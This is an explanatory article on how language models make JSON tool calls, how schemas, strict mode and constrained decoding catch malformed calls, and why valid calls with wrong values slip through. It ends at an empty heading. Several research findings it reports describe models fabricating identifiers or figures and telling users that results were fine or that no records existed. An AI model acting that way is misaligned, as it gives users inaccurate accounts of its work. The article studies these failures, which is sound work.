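# How reliable are JSON tool calls by language models, and is code a better alternative?

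## How a model calls a tool through JSON, and how a call goes wrong

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot read a calendar, issue a refund or query a database on its own. Developers therefore give it tools, which are functions that a surrounding program (the application) runs when the model writes a request for them. A tool call is such a request, including the values the function needs. Usually, the model writes each call as an object in JSON, a common text format that organizes data into named fields, and the application runs the function and returns the result to the model. This is called JSON tool calling, or function calling.

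JSON tool calls sometimes fail. A model may include a field that the function does not have, put text where a number belongs, or write a well-formed call that refunds the wrong customer. Developers disagree about the remedy, and some would have the model write code that uses the tools directly. Much of the disagreement is about where in the process mistakes occur and whether software can detect them.

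### The loop

A calendar assistant, for example, might have two tools. `find_events(date, attendee)` returns the events on a given day that include a given person. `update_event(event_id, start, duration_minutes, notify)` changes an existing event. On Monday 7 December 2026, a user in London writes, "Move my Thursday meeting with Ana to 3 pm and keep its length."

The application sends the model's provider this message together with a definition of each tool. A definition consists of a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which lists the tool's parameters, their types and which of them the call must include. Developers write the schema in a standard notation, JSON Schema. For `update_event` the definition might look like this:

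```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "description": "Change the time or length of an existing event.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": {"type": "string",
                   "description": "An id returned by find_events"},
      "start": {"type": "string", "format": "date-time"},
      "duration_minutes": {"type": "integer"},
      "notify": {"type": "boolean",
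                 "description": "Email the attendees. Default: false"}
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "start", "duration_minutes"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The provider then pastes the definitions into the prompt as text. OpenAI's guide to function calling explains that they go into the system message, the block of standing instructions ahead of the conversation, in a syntax the model has been trained on, and that they count against the model's context limit. Anthropic's *Define tools* prints the template for its own models, which contains a sentence about the available tools, some formatting instructions, and then the definitions under the line "Here are the functions available in JSONSchema format". Strict mode is a provider setting that enforces the schema on tool calls, and one of OpenAI's interfaces tries to apply it by default. Without it, the schema affects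 the model only as part of the prompt, which makes a well-formed call likely but doesn't guarantee one. This is consistent with Anthropic's advice to developers that detailed descriptions are by far the most important factor in how well tools work.

Next the model generates its reply, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For the request about Ana, the right reply is a call to `find_events` with the arguments `{"date": "2026-12-10", "attendee": "Ana"}`. OpenAI's interface delivers the call as the tool's name, a call identifier and a string of JSON-encoded arguments. A reply can contain several calls or none.

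From here on the application does the work. It parses the string into data, checks the data and runs the function. "The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it; nor does the model receive the code behind a tool, only the schema and whatever comes back. Suppose the calendar returns two events:

```json
[
  {"event_id": "evt_4821", "title": "Budget: Ana and you",
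   "start": "2026-12-10T10:00:00Z", "duration_minutes": 60},
  {"event_id": "evt_4830", "title": "Company all-hands",
   "start": "2026-12-10T13:00:00Z", "duration_minutes": 45}
]
```

The application labels this result with the identifier of the call and sends it to the model in a new request, along with the tool definitions, the user's message and the model's own call. One call with its result makes up a step. A turn is longer: it takes in one user message and everything the model does before the next. The loop goes round until the model replies without calling a tool. In this case one more call should do it, to `update_event`:

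```json
{"event_id": "evt_4821",
 "start": "2026-12-10T15:00:00Z",
 "duration_minutes": 60}
```

The new start time combines the user's "3 pm" with Thursday's date. The call leaves out `notify`, which is optional, because the user said nothing about emails. `event_id` and `duration_minutes` aren't in the request, so the model has to copy them from the result of the first step. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the chapter on tools in the specification of an open standard for connecting models to outside software, recommends linking calls this way in general. The protocol keeps no session, so a server that needs to link one call to the next returns an identifier, and the model has to include it in the later call. The protocol treats the identifier like any other string, and if the model copies the wrong one, the second step builds on that mistake.

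### What a schema can check

*JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft of the standard, defines a schema as a list of rules that divide all possible JSON documents into those within a set and those outside it. A validator is a program that applies the rules to one document. In the calendar example, it will reject a call if `duration_minutes` is not a whole number (the `type` rule) or if `event_id` is missing (the `required` rule).

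Other parts of the schema restrict a call less than they appear to. The `description` fields guide the model but don't affect validation. Many validators don't enforce `format`, so they accept `"start": "3 pm"` because it is a string. A schema also accepts extra fields unless its author sets `"additionalProperties": false`. The Model Context Protocol's specification gives the example of a tool that takes no parameters, where the schema `{"type": "object"}` still accepts an object with any fields.

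Schema validation also cannot check a value against outside data, however the schema is written. The draft by Dusseault and colleagues requires validation rules to accept or reject an input based only on the schema and the input itself. A validator can confirm that `"evt_4821"` is a string, but without access to the calendar it cannot confirm that an event with that id exists or that it is the meeting with Ana. The draft allows a separate check against outside data but leaves it out of scope.

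Working validators follow this division closely. The one in *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for testing and refining tool calls, first checks that every required field is present and that there are no undefined fields. It then compares types and applies further constraints, such as numeric bounds or a fixed list of allowed values. An optional check of meaning comes last, in which a second language model reads the descriptions in the schema. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) uses fewer rules: the tool must exist, the argument names must match, no required argument may be missing, and the types must fit. Neither set of rules tests whether the call does what the user wanted.

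A tool call is schema-valid if it satisfies the schema, even if it is the wrong call. It is correct if it goes to the right tool with the right values for the task.

### Seven bad calls

Each call below is an attempt at the second step, the update of Ana's meeting.

| Kind of error | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Unparseable JSON | `update_event` with `{"event_id": "evt_4821", "start": "2026-12-10T15:` |
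| Tool that does not exist | `reschedule_event` with `{"event_id": "evt_4821", "start": "2026-12-10T15:00:00Z"}` |
| Invented parameter | `update_event` with `{"event_id": "evt_4821", "start": "2026-12-10T15:00:00Z", "duration_minutes": 60, "timezone": "Europe/London"}` |
| Missing required field | `update_event` with `{"event_id": "evt_4821", "start": "2026-12-10T15:00:00Z"}` |
| Type violation | `update_event` with `{"event_id": "evt_4821", "start": "2026-12-10T15:00:00Z", "duration_minutes": "60"}` |
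| Fabricated value | `update_event` with `{"event_id": "ana-thursday", "start": "2026-12-10T15:00:00Z", "duration_minutes": 60}` |
| Valid call to the wrong event | `update_event` with `{"event_id": "evt_4830", "start": "2026-12-10T15:00:00Z", "duration_minutes": 45}` |

The first failure often happens because the model reaches its output limit before closing the JSON object. Some settings still pass the incomplete object to the application. For example, AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* describes a streaming option that sends arguments as they arrive, without first checking that they form valid JSON.

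Invented parameter names tend to be plausible. *TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives real examples, including a film search whose parameters were `startyear`, `endyear` and `minimdb`. The model wrote `releasestart`, `releaseend` and `imdbrating`, which a human programmer working from memory might also have written. The `timezone` in the table is a similar guess, since many calendar programs have that field but this one does not. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* lists parameters that do not exist in the schema among the common symptoms.

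A model can easily leave out `duration_minutes` here because the user asked to keep the length, and omitting the field seems to do that. Type violations, where the model supplies a value of the wrong type, are more mechanical. Kokane and colleagues record the string `"True"` where a tool required a boolean, and Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers but may receive `"two"` or `"2"`.

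A fabricated value fills a real parameter but has no basis in the request or in earlier results. In the table's example, the model has skipped `find_events`, or lost track of its result, and made up a realistic-looking id. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives a simpler example. If a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place and the tool requires a location, the model may fill in New York. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of work on how agents fail, cites an explanation from the older benchmark NoisyToolBench that models tend to supply a plausible value where a person would ask a question, because they learn by predicting the next token.

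The last call in the table is well formed, but it has the wrong event's id. `find_events` returned the company all-hands because Ana attends it, and the call uses that event's id and its correct length, 45 minutes. The call moves the all-hands to 3 pm and leaves Ana's meeting where it was.

Researchers classify these errors differently, which affects comparisons of their counts. Kokane and colleagues classify a missing required argument as a wrong value, while *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how well models recover from tool errors, groups it with irrelevant parameters under wrong keys. Both lists also include problems that can't be identified from a single call. Kokane and colleagues count calls that the model repeats or never makes, and *CRITICTOOL* has a category for timeouts and refused permissions, which may not be the model's fault.

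### Visible and silent errors

Ordinary code can catch the errors in the first five calls in the table before anything runs, because the JSON does not parse, the tool name is not on the list, or the fields do not match the schema. The last two calls match the schema, so a validator accepts them. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. According to the paper, code can detect some types of error, and constrained decoding can prevent some by blocking, at each token, every continuation that would break the schema. Wrong values and unnecessary calls are hard to detect in these ways.

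*RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, counts an error as silent if the data is schema-valid but wrong and raises no exception, a criterion it takes from earlier work on tool results by Sun and colleagues. The fabricated id is a borderline case. It passes the validator, but a well-built calendar service will fail to find `ana-thursday` and return an error, so the mistake is caught only after validation. If the model had guessed an id that happened to exist, or made up a duration of 30 minutes, the service would have carried out the change and reported success.

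How many faulty calls go unreported therefore depends on the service that receives them as well as on the model. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a commercial people-search service whose schema declared a job-level field as a plain string. A query for `vice_president`, a term the vendor did not use, returned zero people and no error. When another query gave company size in a malformed range, the service dropped the filter and returned 160,884 records, most of them from companies outside the range. A stricter service would have rejected both calls. A careful caller might be suspicious of the empty result, but not of the long, plausible one.

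A visible error helps the model only if the application puts the error message into the next request in place of a result. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives the example of a message that the required `location` is missing, and adds that Claude will retry an invalid call two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol changed their rules to get such messages to the model, in the proposal *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*. Under the old wording, some servers reported bad arguments in a form that reached the application but not the model. The proposal's example is a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past, a condition its JSON Schema could not express. The coding assistant Cursor would fill in 2024 as the year, get no explanation, and send the same call three times. Servers now have to report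 such failures as part of the tool's result. A call to an unknown tool still counts as a protocol error, and the application may choose whether to pass it on.

A visible error usually leads to a retry or, at worst, stops the task with a message. After a silent error, the model receives a result that looks like success, tells the user that the meeting has moved, and takes any further steps as if it had. A count of rejected calls doesn't include silent errors.

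There are three main views on how to prevent bad tool calls. The first is to enforce the schema, through strict mode or validation before every call, so that a malformed call never reaches a tool. The second is to reduce errors of meaning, because, its proponents argue, valid calls with the wrong content do the most harm. The third is to let the model write a script that calls the tools as functions (programmatic tool calling). The script can then pass an event's id and length from `find_events` to `update_event` as variables, so the model doesn't have to copy them.

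## The case for enforcing the schema

The people who build strict mode treat malformed calls as an engineering problem that software can fix. If the schema asks for an integer, they think the software that selects the model's tokens should block the quotation mark that begins `"60"`. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, the paper behind the open-source library Outlines, argued that rigid formats can be hard or costly to teach a model through further training, and proposed guaranteeing them during generation. Model providers now promote the same approach. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* promises a codebase that "no longer needs failover logic or complex error handling". AWS expects the same setting to reduce failed requests and retries on Amazon Bedrock, its service for running models, and OpenAI recommends always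 leaving strict mode on.

### How the mask works

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Constrained decoding intervenes just before the conversion. It works out which tokens could still lead to a schema-valid call, given the text so far, and sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, which describes a widely cited engine for this purpose, note that the permitted tokens keep their probabilities relative to one another. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and m(v) is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a blocked one, the new probability is

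p′(v) = m(v) p(v) / Σ m(u) p(u)

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

To find m, the software first translates the schema into a grammar or a finite automaton. A finite automaton has a set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each state and character. An automaton for a positive whole number needs only two states, one before the first digit and one after it. Because a token can be several characters long, *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines it as valid in state q if reading all its characters from q leads to a live state, meaning one from which the automaton can still reach an accepting state.

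Checking the whole vocabulary against this rule at every step is slow. Willard and Louf's main contribution was to do the checking in advance. Their method builds an index of the valid tokens for each state, so finding the mask during generation takes a single lookup, and the average lookup time does not grow with the vocabulary.

Suppose the calendar assistant is moving Ana's meeting and has written the event's id, the new start time and `"duration_minutes": `. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate a model about to make the type violation.

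| Next token | Model's probability | Valid for an integer? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.55 | no | 0 |
| `60` | 0.36 | yes | 0.90 |
| `null` | 0.05 | no | 0 |
| `45` | 0.04 | yes | 0.10 |

The permitted tokens had a combined probability of 0.40, so the software divides each one's probability by 0.40. The quotation mark was the most likely token, but its probability is now zero. The model cannot write the string `"60"` because the mask blocks every token that starts with a quotation mark. The number `60` is still nine times as likely as `45`.

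After `60`, the model can write another digit, a comma or the closing brace. The brace is valid only because all three required fields are present. If `duration_minutes` were missing, the mask would block the brace. After a comma, the model has to write `notify`, the only field left, so it cannot invent a `timezone` parameter. For the value of `notify`, the model might assign a probability of 0.60 to a quotation mark (the start of the string `"false"`), 0.30 to `false` and 0.10 to `true`. Masking reduces the quotation mark to 0 and rescales the other two to 0.75 and 0.25.

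Because the mask applies to one token at a time, it can also change what a call contains. Suppose that after `60` the model closes the object with probability 0.7 and writes a comma with probability 0.3, and that without the mask the comma would lead to `timezone` nine times out of ten and otherwise to `notify`. The mask allows the comma because `notify` could follow it, but then blocks `timezone`, so `notify` takes all the probability. The model would include `notify` in 3% of its calls without the mask, and includes it in 30% with the mask. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, describe masking as common practice for models that write from left to right. They study models that fill in many positions at once, for which they regard exact sampling from the valid outputs as intractable and instead enforce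 the constraint step by step.

A finite automaton cannot handle objects nested to arbitrary depth, because it has no memory of how many are still open. XGrammar therefore uses a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack that records the open objects and lists. The stack has infinitely many possible states, so no index can cover them all. But Dong and colleagues found that, with Llama 3.1's vocabulary and a JSON grammar, the validity of only 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens depended on the whole stack. The engine could check the rest in advance.

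Enforcing a schema is harder for tool calls because a model mixes free text with calls, and each tool has its own schema. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that lets the model write freely until it produces a tag containing a tool's name. The engine then applies the grammar for that tool's arguments until the call ends. The paper reports that the engine compiles tool-calling grammars more than six times as fast as earlier engines, which is useful when every request brings a different set of dozens or hundreds of tools. SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for serving models, now include the engine.

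### What strict mode asks of a schema

OpenAI's strict mode sets two main conditions. Every object in the schema must have `additionalProperties` set to false, and every field must be required. The calendar schema meets the first condition but fails the second, because `notify` is optional. The remedy is to require the field and let its value be null:

```json
"notify": {"type": ["boolean", "null"]}
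```

The correct call for Ana's meeting then ends with `"notify": null`, and the application has to treat null the same as a missing field.

If a developer asks for strict mode with the original schema, OpenAI rejects the request and lists what is missing. If the developer doesn't mention strict mode, the Responses interface tries to convert the schema. If that fails, it falls back to best-effort calling and marks the tool `strict: false` in its response. Chat Completions doesn't enforce the schema unless asked. Strict mode also switches off when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn. A developer who has never checked the `strict` field may therefore wrongly assume that the schema is being enforced.

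Anthropic's equivalent is also a `strict: true` setting on the tool. It began as a public beta with a version label from November 2025 and is now generally available. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, it also requires `additionalProperties` to be false, but it allows optional fields. One request can include up to 20 strict tools, which together can have at most 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters of mixed type. A field that allows null has a mixed type, so a developer who reuses a schema written for OpenAI may reach the limit of 16.

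Anthropic sets the limits because each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar. Letting fields appear in any order causes similar growth, because an automaton then has to record which fields the call already contains. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of constrained decoding for models that write many tokens at once, proves that k required fields in any order can force a finite automaton to have at least 2^k states, or more than a million for twenty fields. A fixed order avoids this, and Anthropic's strict calls use one, with required fields before optional ones.

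Anthropic rejects schemas with rules it can't enforce, including minimum and maximum values, string lengths and recursion. It also stops compiling a schema after 180 seconds. It advises developers who hit these limits to reserve strict mode for tools where a violation causes real problems, and to rely on Claude's "natural adherence" for simpler ones. This advice is more modest than its marketing and implies that Anthropic doesn't expect many malformed calls to simple tools even without the mask.

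### Checking the call afterwards

A weaker form of enforcement validates the finished call and retries after an error, without constraining generation. This works with any model, even if the developer cannot access its token probabilities. OpenAI's interface supports this approach by accepting error codes or plain text as a tool's output. Anthropic lists not having to validate and retry as one of the benefits of strict mode.

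Allowing retries adds almost no overhead when the first call is valid. When it isn't, the application pays for another request containing the whole conversation, and the user waits. If every attempt fails with the same probability f, independently of the others, a valid call takes 1/(1 − f) attempts on average. The chance that n attempts all fail is f^n, which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. Dang and Ermon make the same objection to methods that sample first and check later for the kind of model they study, since these methods cannot guarantee a valid output within a fixed number of samples.

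How much this matters depends on the failure rate, f. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested constrained decoding on schemas from real software and included a run without constraints. In that run, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, produced valid output for 90% of function-call schemas but only 13% of a hard set from GitHub with 100 to 500 fields each. If failures were independent, three attempts would leave 0.1% of calls invalid at the first rate (f = 0.10) and about 66% at the second (f = 0.87). Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because a model that fails on a schema once will probably fail on it again unless the error message helps. These rates are a poor guide to the large models of 2026, but they show how much less effective retrying becomes on complicated schemas.

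With retries, a validator can apply all of JSON Schema, including the rules that strict mode rejects, and the application can add checks that no schema expresses, such as whether an event exists. Retrying also distorts the model's choices less than masking does. In the `timezone` example, 73% of unconstrained calls would be valid from that point on, so sampling until a call passed would take about 1.4 attempts on average. About 4% of the accepted calls would contain `notify`, compared with 30% under the mask.

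Masking no longer has to slow generation. On function-call schemas, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a single A100 graphics processor, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints and about 30 with either Outlines or the grammar module of llama.cpp. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to compile a schema. But Guidance, another open-source engine, took 6.4 milliseconds per token. When the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the rest of a field's name, Guidance can write it without running the model. Li and colleagues report almost no added delay with XGrammar-2, so for most tools the remaining delay comes from compiling the schema the first time.

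### Schemas that cannot express the mistake

Enforcement can only be as strict as the schema. If a field's type is `string`, the mask permits any string, so the model can still make one up. OpenAI therefore advises developers to design schemas that can't represent invalid states. For example, it warns against `toggle_light(on: bool, off: bool)`, which allows a call that turns the light both on and off. A single field whose only permitted values are `on` and `off` prevents this.

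A fixed list of permitted values like this is an enum, and under a mask the model can only write tokens that spell out one of those values. If the people-search service had used an enum for job levels, the model could not have sent `vice_president`. Enums can also replace rules that an engine doesn't support. Anthropic's example of a flight-search tool lists the numbers 1 to 10 as the permitted values for `passengers`. This has the same effect as setting a minimum and maximum, which strict mode rejects.

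The most effective change may be to remove a parameter. If the application already knows an order's id from an earlier menu, OpenAI suggests giving the model a `submit_refund()` tool with no parameters and filling in the id with code. The calendar assistant could handle `event_id` the same way when the user has opened the meeting before typing the request, so the model couldn't move the company all-hands by mistake. OpenAI also recommends merging functions that always run one after the other, so the model doesn't have to carry values between them. These designs prevent some errors of meaning as well as form, but only where the developer knows the right value, or the full list of possible values, in advance.

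### Where the guarantee leaks

Anthropic names three cases in which a strict call can still break its schema. If Claude refuses a request on safety grounds, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. If the output reaches its token limit, the call may be incomplete. And strict mode doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of enum values, so a model may write "Conversation Topic 3" where the schema has "Conversation topic 3". The application can detect the first two cases by checking the stop reason, but the third raises no error.

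Masks can also stop a model from calling a tool it needs. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that when a developer requires the reply to fit a JSON schema, the mask can block the tag that opens a tool call, because the tag isn't part of the reply's grammar. Anthropic avoids this by applying that grammar only to the reply.

Engines also differ in how much of JSON Schema they support. Geng and colleagues counted how many schemas each engine accepted without an error, and how many of those led to valid output. The results are from January 2025. The open-source engines ran Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, while OpenAI and Google's Gemini used their own models, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

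| Engine | Function-call schemas accepted | With valid output | Hard GitHub schemas accepted | With valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | not reported |

The commercial services accepted fewer schemas than the open-source engines but nearly always produced valid output for those they did accept. The open-source engines failed more often, sometimes because they timed out. Geng and colleagues also ran the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories, most of them covering a single feature of the language. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 categories, but in 38 it allowed at least one text that the schema forbids. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 categories and allowed forbidden text in one.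 A compile failure is safer for developers because it appears before any tool runs.

XGrammar has changed since then, but Cao and colleagues found the same kind of gap in October 2026. They took 305 schemas that their own compiler had rejected because of two rules, `oneOf` (a value must match exactly one of several alternatives) and `allOf` (it must match all of them). XGrammar 0.2.8, in its strict setting, compiled 298 of them. For 124 of these, the researchers found a complete JSON text that XGrammar accepted but the original schema did not. One schema used `oneOf` with a list of types that included both integer and number. XGrammar accepted `0`, which breaks the rule because it is both. XGrammar also accepted `0` for a schema that required an object.

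The 124 cases don't give an error rate for XGrammar. Cao and colleagues chose schemas already known to be difficult, and they tested what the engine would permit, which may include texts a model would hardly ever write. But their search was limited, so the true number among the 305 could be higher.

Ordinary tool schemas seldom need `oneOf`, but they use simpler rules that an engine may not support. In *STAGE* (2026), a study of turning text into JSON, the version of XGrammar built into vLLM compiled 798 of 851 test schemas. The other 53 used `format`, `multipleOf` or `uniqueItems`. The calendar schema uses `format` for its start time, so that setup would not have supported it either, though Anthropic's strict mode does. *STAGE* also found that the grammar improved the structure of the output but not its values. A developer who needs the full schema enforced can also run an ordinary validator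 once on each finished call, and for most tools it will seldom reject anything.

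## The case that the worst errors are valid calls with wrong content

If a validator rejects few calls, the calls may be good, or they may be wrong in ways the validator can't detect. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a paper about AI agents in factories, gives an example of the second case. The developers had given Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, twelve analytics tools that took plain strings. When a user asked for quality problems at the bonding station, the model made up a plausible identifier for the station. The query returned no rows, and the model reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a later experiment with 72 calls, 43% of the identifiers were fabricated.

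People who want to tackle errors of meaning first cite silent failures like this one. Strict mode would not have prevented it, because the identifier was a valid string, and a required field can even push a model to make up a value. Writing the call in Python would not have helped either, because the model still would not have known the station's identifier. It needed to look the identifier up, ask for it or choose it from a list.

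Models rarely notice such failures on their own. *SilentProbe* ran twelve models against live commercial services and examined 94 conversations in which the final query returned no rows. In 11 of these, the model tried another value but never found the data. In 41% of the 94, the model told the user that no matching records existed, sometimes with a caveat, and in 12% it made up a figure.

### How common each error is

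In early benchmarks, wrong values were not much more common than other errors. Kokane and colleagues ran 13 models on 150 queries and sorted the failures into seven patterns. The best model, a GPT-4 version from January 2024, completed 73% of the queries. By their scoring, 94% of its calls had no wrong values, and the same share had no invented parameters. It failed most often by making too few calls, for example by answering only the first of several questions in a query.

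*HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on requests to a phone assistant and named parameter-name errors as a major source of failure. But the parameter names in its examples are correct. Given the request "Help me find a mail", a model set `keyword` to "mail" and `max_results` to "10". The tool has both parameters, but the user hadn't given a value for either, so the model made the values up. Checking the parameter names would not have caught this.

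Newer counts show fewer invented names. In August 2026, Yeats and colleagues published results for 18 open-weight models on 750 problems that each needed a single call. They also ran five of the models on 35,781 requests from Glaive, a public dataset. The table gives each error as a share of all responses.

| Model and test | Wrong value | Unneeded call | Missing field | Invented tool or parameter | Wrong type | Unparseable |
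|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| watt-tool-70B, 750 problems | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 750 problems | 4.8% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, 750 problems | 5.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Glaive | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0% |

Wrong values are the most common error in every row, but on the 750 problems a validator could still catch 43% to 50% of these models' errors, most of them type violations. Type violations are very rare on Glaive, where every tool is in Python. The 750 problems include 150 in Java and JavaScript, on which all three models did much worse, so the type violations probably come mainly from those. On Glaive, about five in six of Qwen3-8B's errors would have passed a validator.

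In longer conversations, models also choose the wrong action. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on 1,024 tasks in dialogues modelled on real user logs. Type violations made up only 1.3% of GPT-5's errors, 1.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 2.9% of Grok 4's. Wrong values accounted for 7%, 15% and 12% of the three models' errors, respectively, and hallucinated parameters, a separate category, for 11%, 8% and 6%. Most of the remaining errors were wrong actions. Redundant calls made up 32% of GPT-5's errors, and a category combining wrong tools and missing information made up 24% of Grok 4's.

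*Agent Seer* (2026) describes a pipeline for generating test scenarios from tool specifications. Of the 360 argument failures it classifies by main cause, 223 are inaccurate values, 31 are wrong types and 11 are wrong names.

Models still make malformed calls. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), which tests agents on unfamiliar tools at four levels of difficulty, GPT-5 left out a required parameter 8.7 times per task at difficulty 10, and MiniMax-M2 did so 13.4 times at difficulty 20. A validator can catch every one of these omissions, so they mainly cause retries, but that many retries could by themselves make a task fail.

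The evidence for somewhat newer models is descriptive. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 tended to finish a plausible result before verifying exact identifiers. It gave the wrong pull request (a proposed code change) as the origin of a Python feature, and it wrote valid-looking calendar files in which attendees had conflicting appointments. In the same tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro still struggled to follow schemas exactly.

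### Why models make up arguments

Missing information is the best-supported cause of hallucinated parameters. Wang and colleagues compared calls at the first turn of a conversation, when the user had given few details, with calls at the last turn, when the details were complete. The rate of hallucinated parameters fell from 8.5% to 6.6% for GPT-4o and from 37% to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B. The usual explanation, still a conjecture, is that models learn to continue text with something likely and treat an empty field the same way.

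*SilentProbe* isolates the effect of missing information better. One service accepted at least 18 department names, but its description gave only one ("e.g. 'executive'"). The models had to search for other departments, and all 88 attempts used an unsupported term. For two other parameters, whose descriptions listed the accepted values, the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. They also did well without documentation when they could guess the values from a public standard, such as `en` and `fr` for languages.

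Models differ a great deal in how readily they guess at missing values. When the same study gave them a search tool with twenty parameters, two models always filled in a field whose value they had no way to work out, such as the marker for the next page of results, while five others never did. All these models were trained to predict text, so that training alone can't explain the difference, and later training is a likelier reason.

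A model may also use names from similar tools. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) changed the schema that models saw while keeping the underlying actions the same. In one version, a merged tool replaced the original ones, and the environment rejected 66% of Qwen3-4B's calls, typically because the model had used an original tool's name. When the researchers ran such calls as the original actions, success rose by 38 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 69 points for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. These models often chose the right action but used a name that wasn't in the schema. The names probably came from their training data, though the models' preference for them doesn't prove it.

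Kokane and colleagues found that models were also less accurate when tools in the same set had similar names. For example, models would choose `get_patent_with_title` when the query also gave a date and needed `get_patent_with_title_and_date`.

Descriptions can mislead even when they look complete. A car-listing service in *SilentProbe* described its condition field as "used or new", although the field also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models wrote `used` in all 23 attempts and got back 21 plausible listings of the wrong kind. An outdated description presumably causes the same error, because if a vendor adds a category without updating the text, nothing in the description indicates that the category exists.

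Another explanation is that training rewards models more for calling a tool than for asking a question, and some results fit this. Yu and colleagues tested models on tasks where the right response was to ask the user for details. GPT-5's accuracy was 32% and Claude Sonnet 4's was 42%, and the models often called a tool instead of asking. *From Text to Voice* (2026) reports that most models it tested were also less reliable on requests where the right response was not to call a tool.

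But a general tendency to call tools doesn't fit all the evidence. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models access to tools and asked them 250 questions that didn't require any. Seventeen models each made needless calls on at most 1.6% of the questions. Llama-3.1-70B did so on 78%, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size, never did. On another 750 questions that did require a tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 skipped the call 16% of the time. Most of these models could tell when a tool was unnecessary, but noticing that a necessary call lacks one value seems to be harder. The difference between Llama and Qwen suggests that training affects needless calls, but Soni compared finished models, so the result can't show which part of the training matters.

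Accuracy also falls as conversations get longer. In Yu and colleagues' dialogues, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 71% on the first task to 45% on the fourth, and no model exceeded 50% when the missing information lay more than two turns back. Later tasks also depended more on earlier ones, so the fall reflects harder tasks as well as longer text. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model's own earlier behaviour influences it too, and that it tends to call a tool again if it has just called one.

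### Whether reasoning training makes it worse

Many recent models learn to write out their reasoning before they act. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether this leads models to make up tools more often. For each of 296 tools, they wrote requests that only that tool could answer, then withheld it. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had a single irrelevant one. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

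Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hallucinated in 35% of cases when given no tools and 55% when given an irrelevant tool. Yin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, to train it to reason before calling tools. The rates rose to 90% and 100%, compared with 41% and 64% after the same training without the reasoning step. Training on mathematics problems without tools also increased both rates.

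The model that reasoned also learned the training task far better, with a final score of 0.45 against 0.28 for the other model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Two models whose reasoning can be switched on and off gave mixed results. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-32B's rate from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tools (about 11 more responses out of 296) and from 47% to 51% with an irrelevant tool. The smaller Qwen3-8B's rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tools, but from 36% to 57% with an irrelevant tool.

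The study also concerns missing tools, not made-up arguments, and it used open models of modest size. Yu and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally better than others at using tools and at recovering details users had left out. Reasoning training can plausibly make a model both more capable and less likely to stop, but it is still unclear whether it increases fabricated values in the largest models of 2026.

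### Pressure to go beyond the schema

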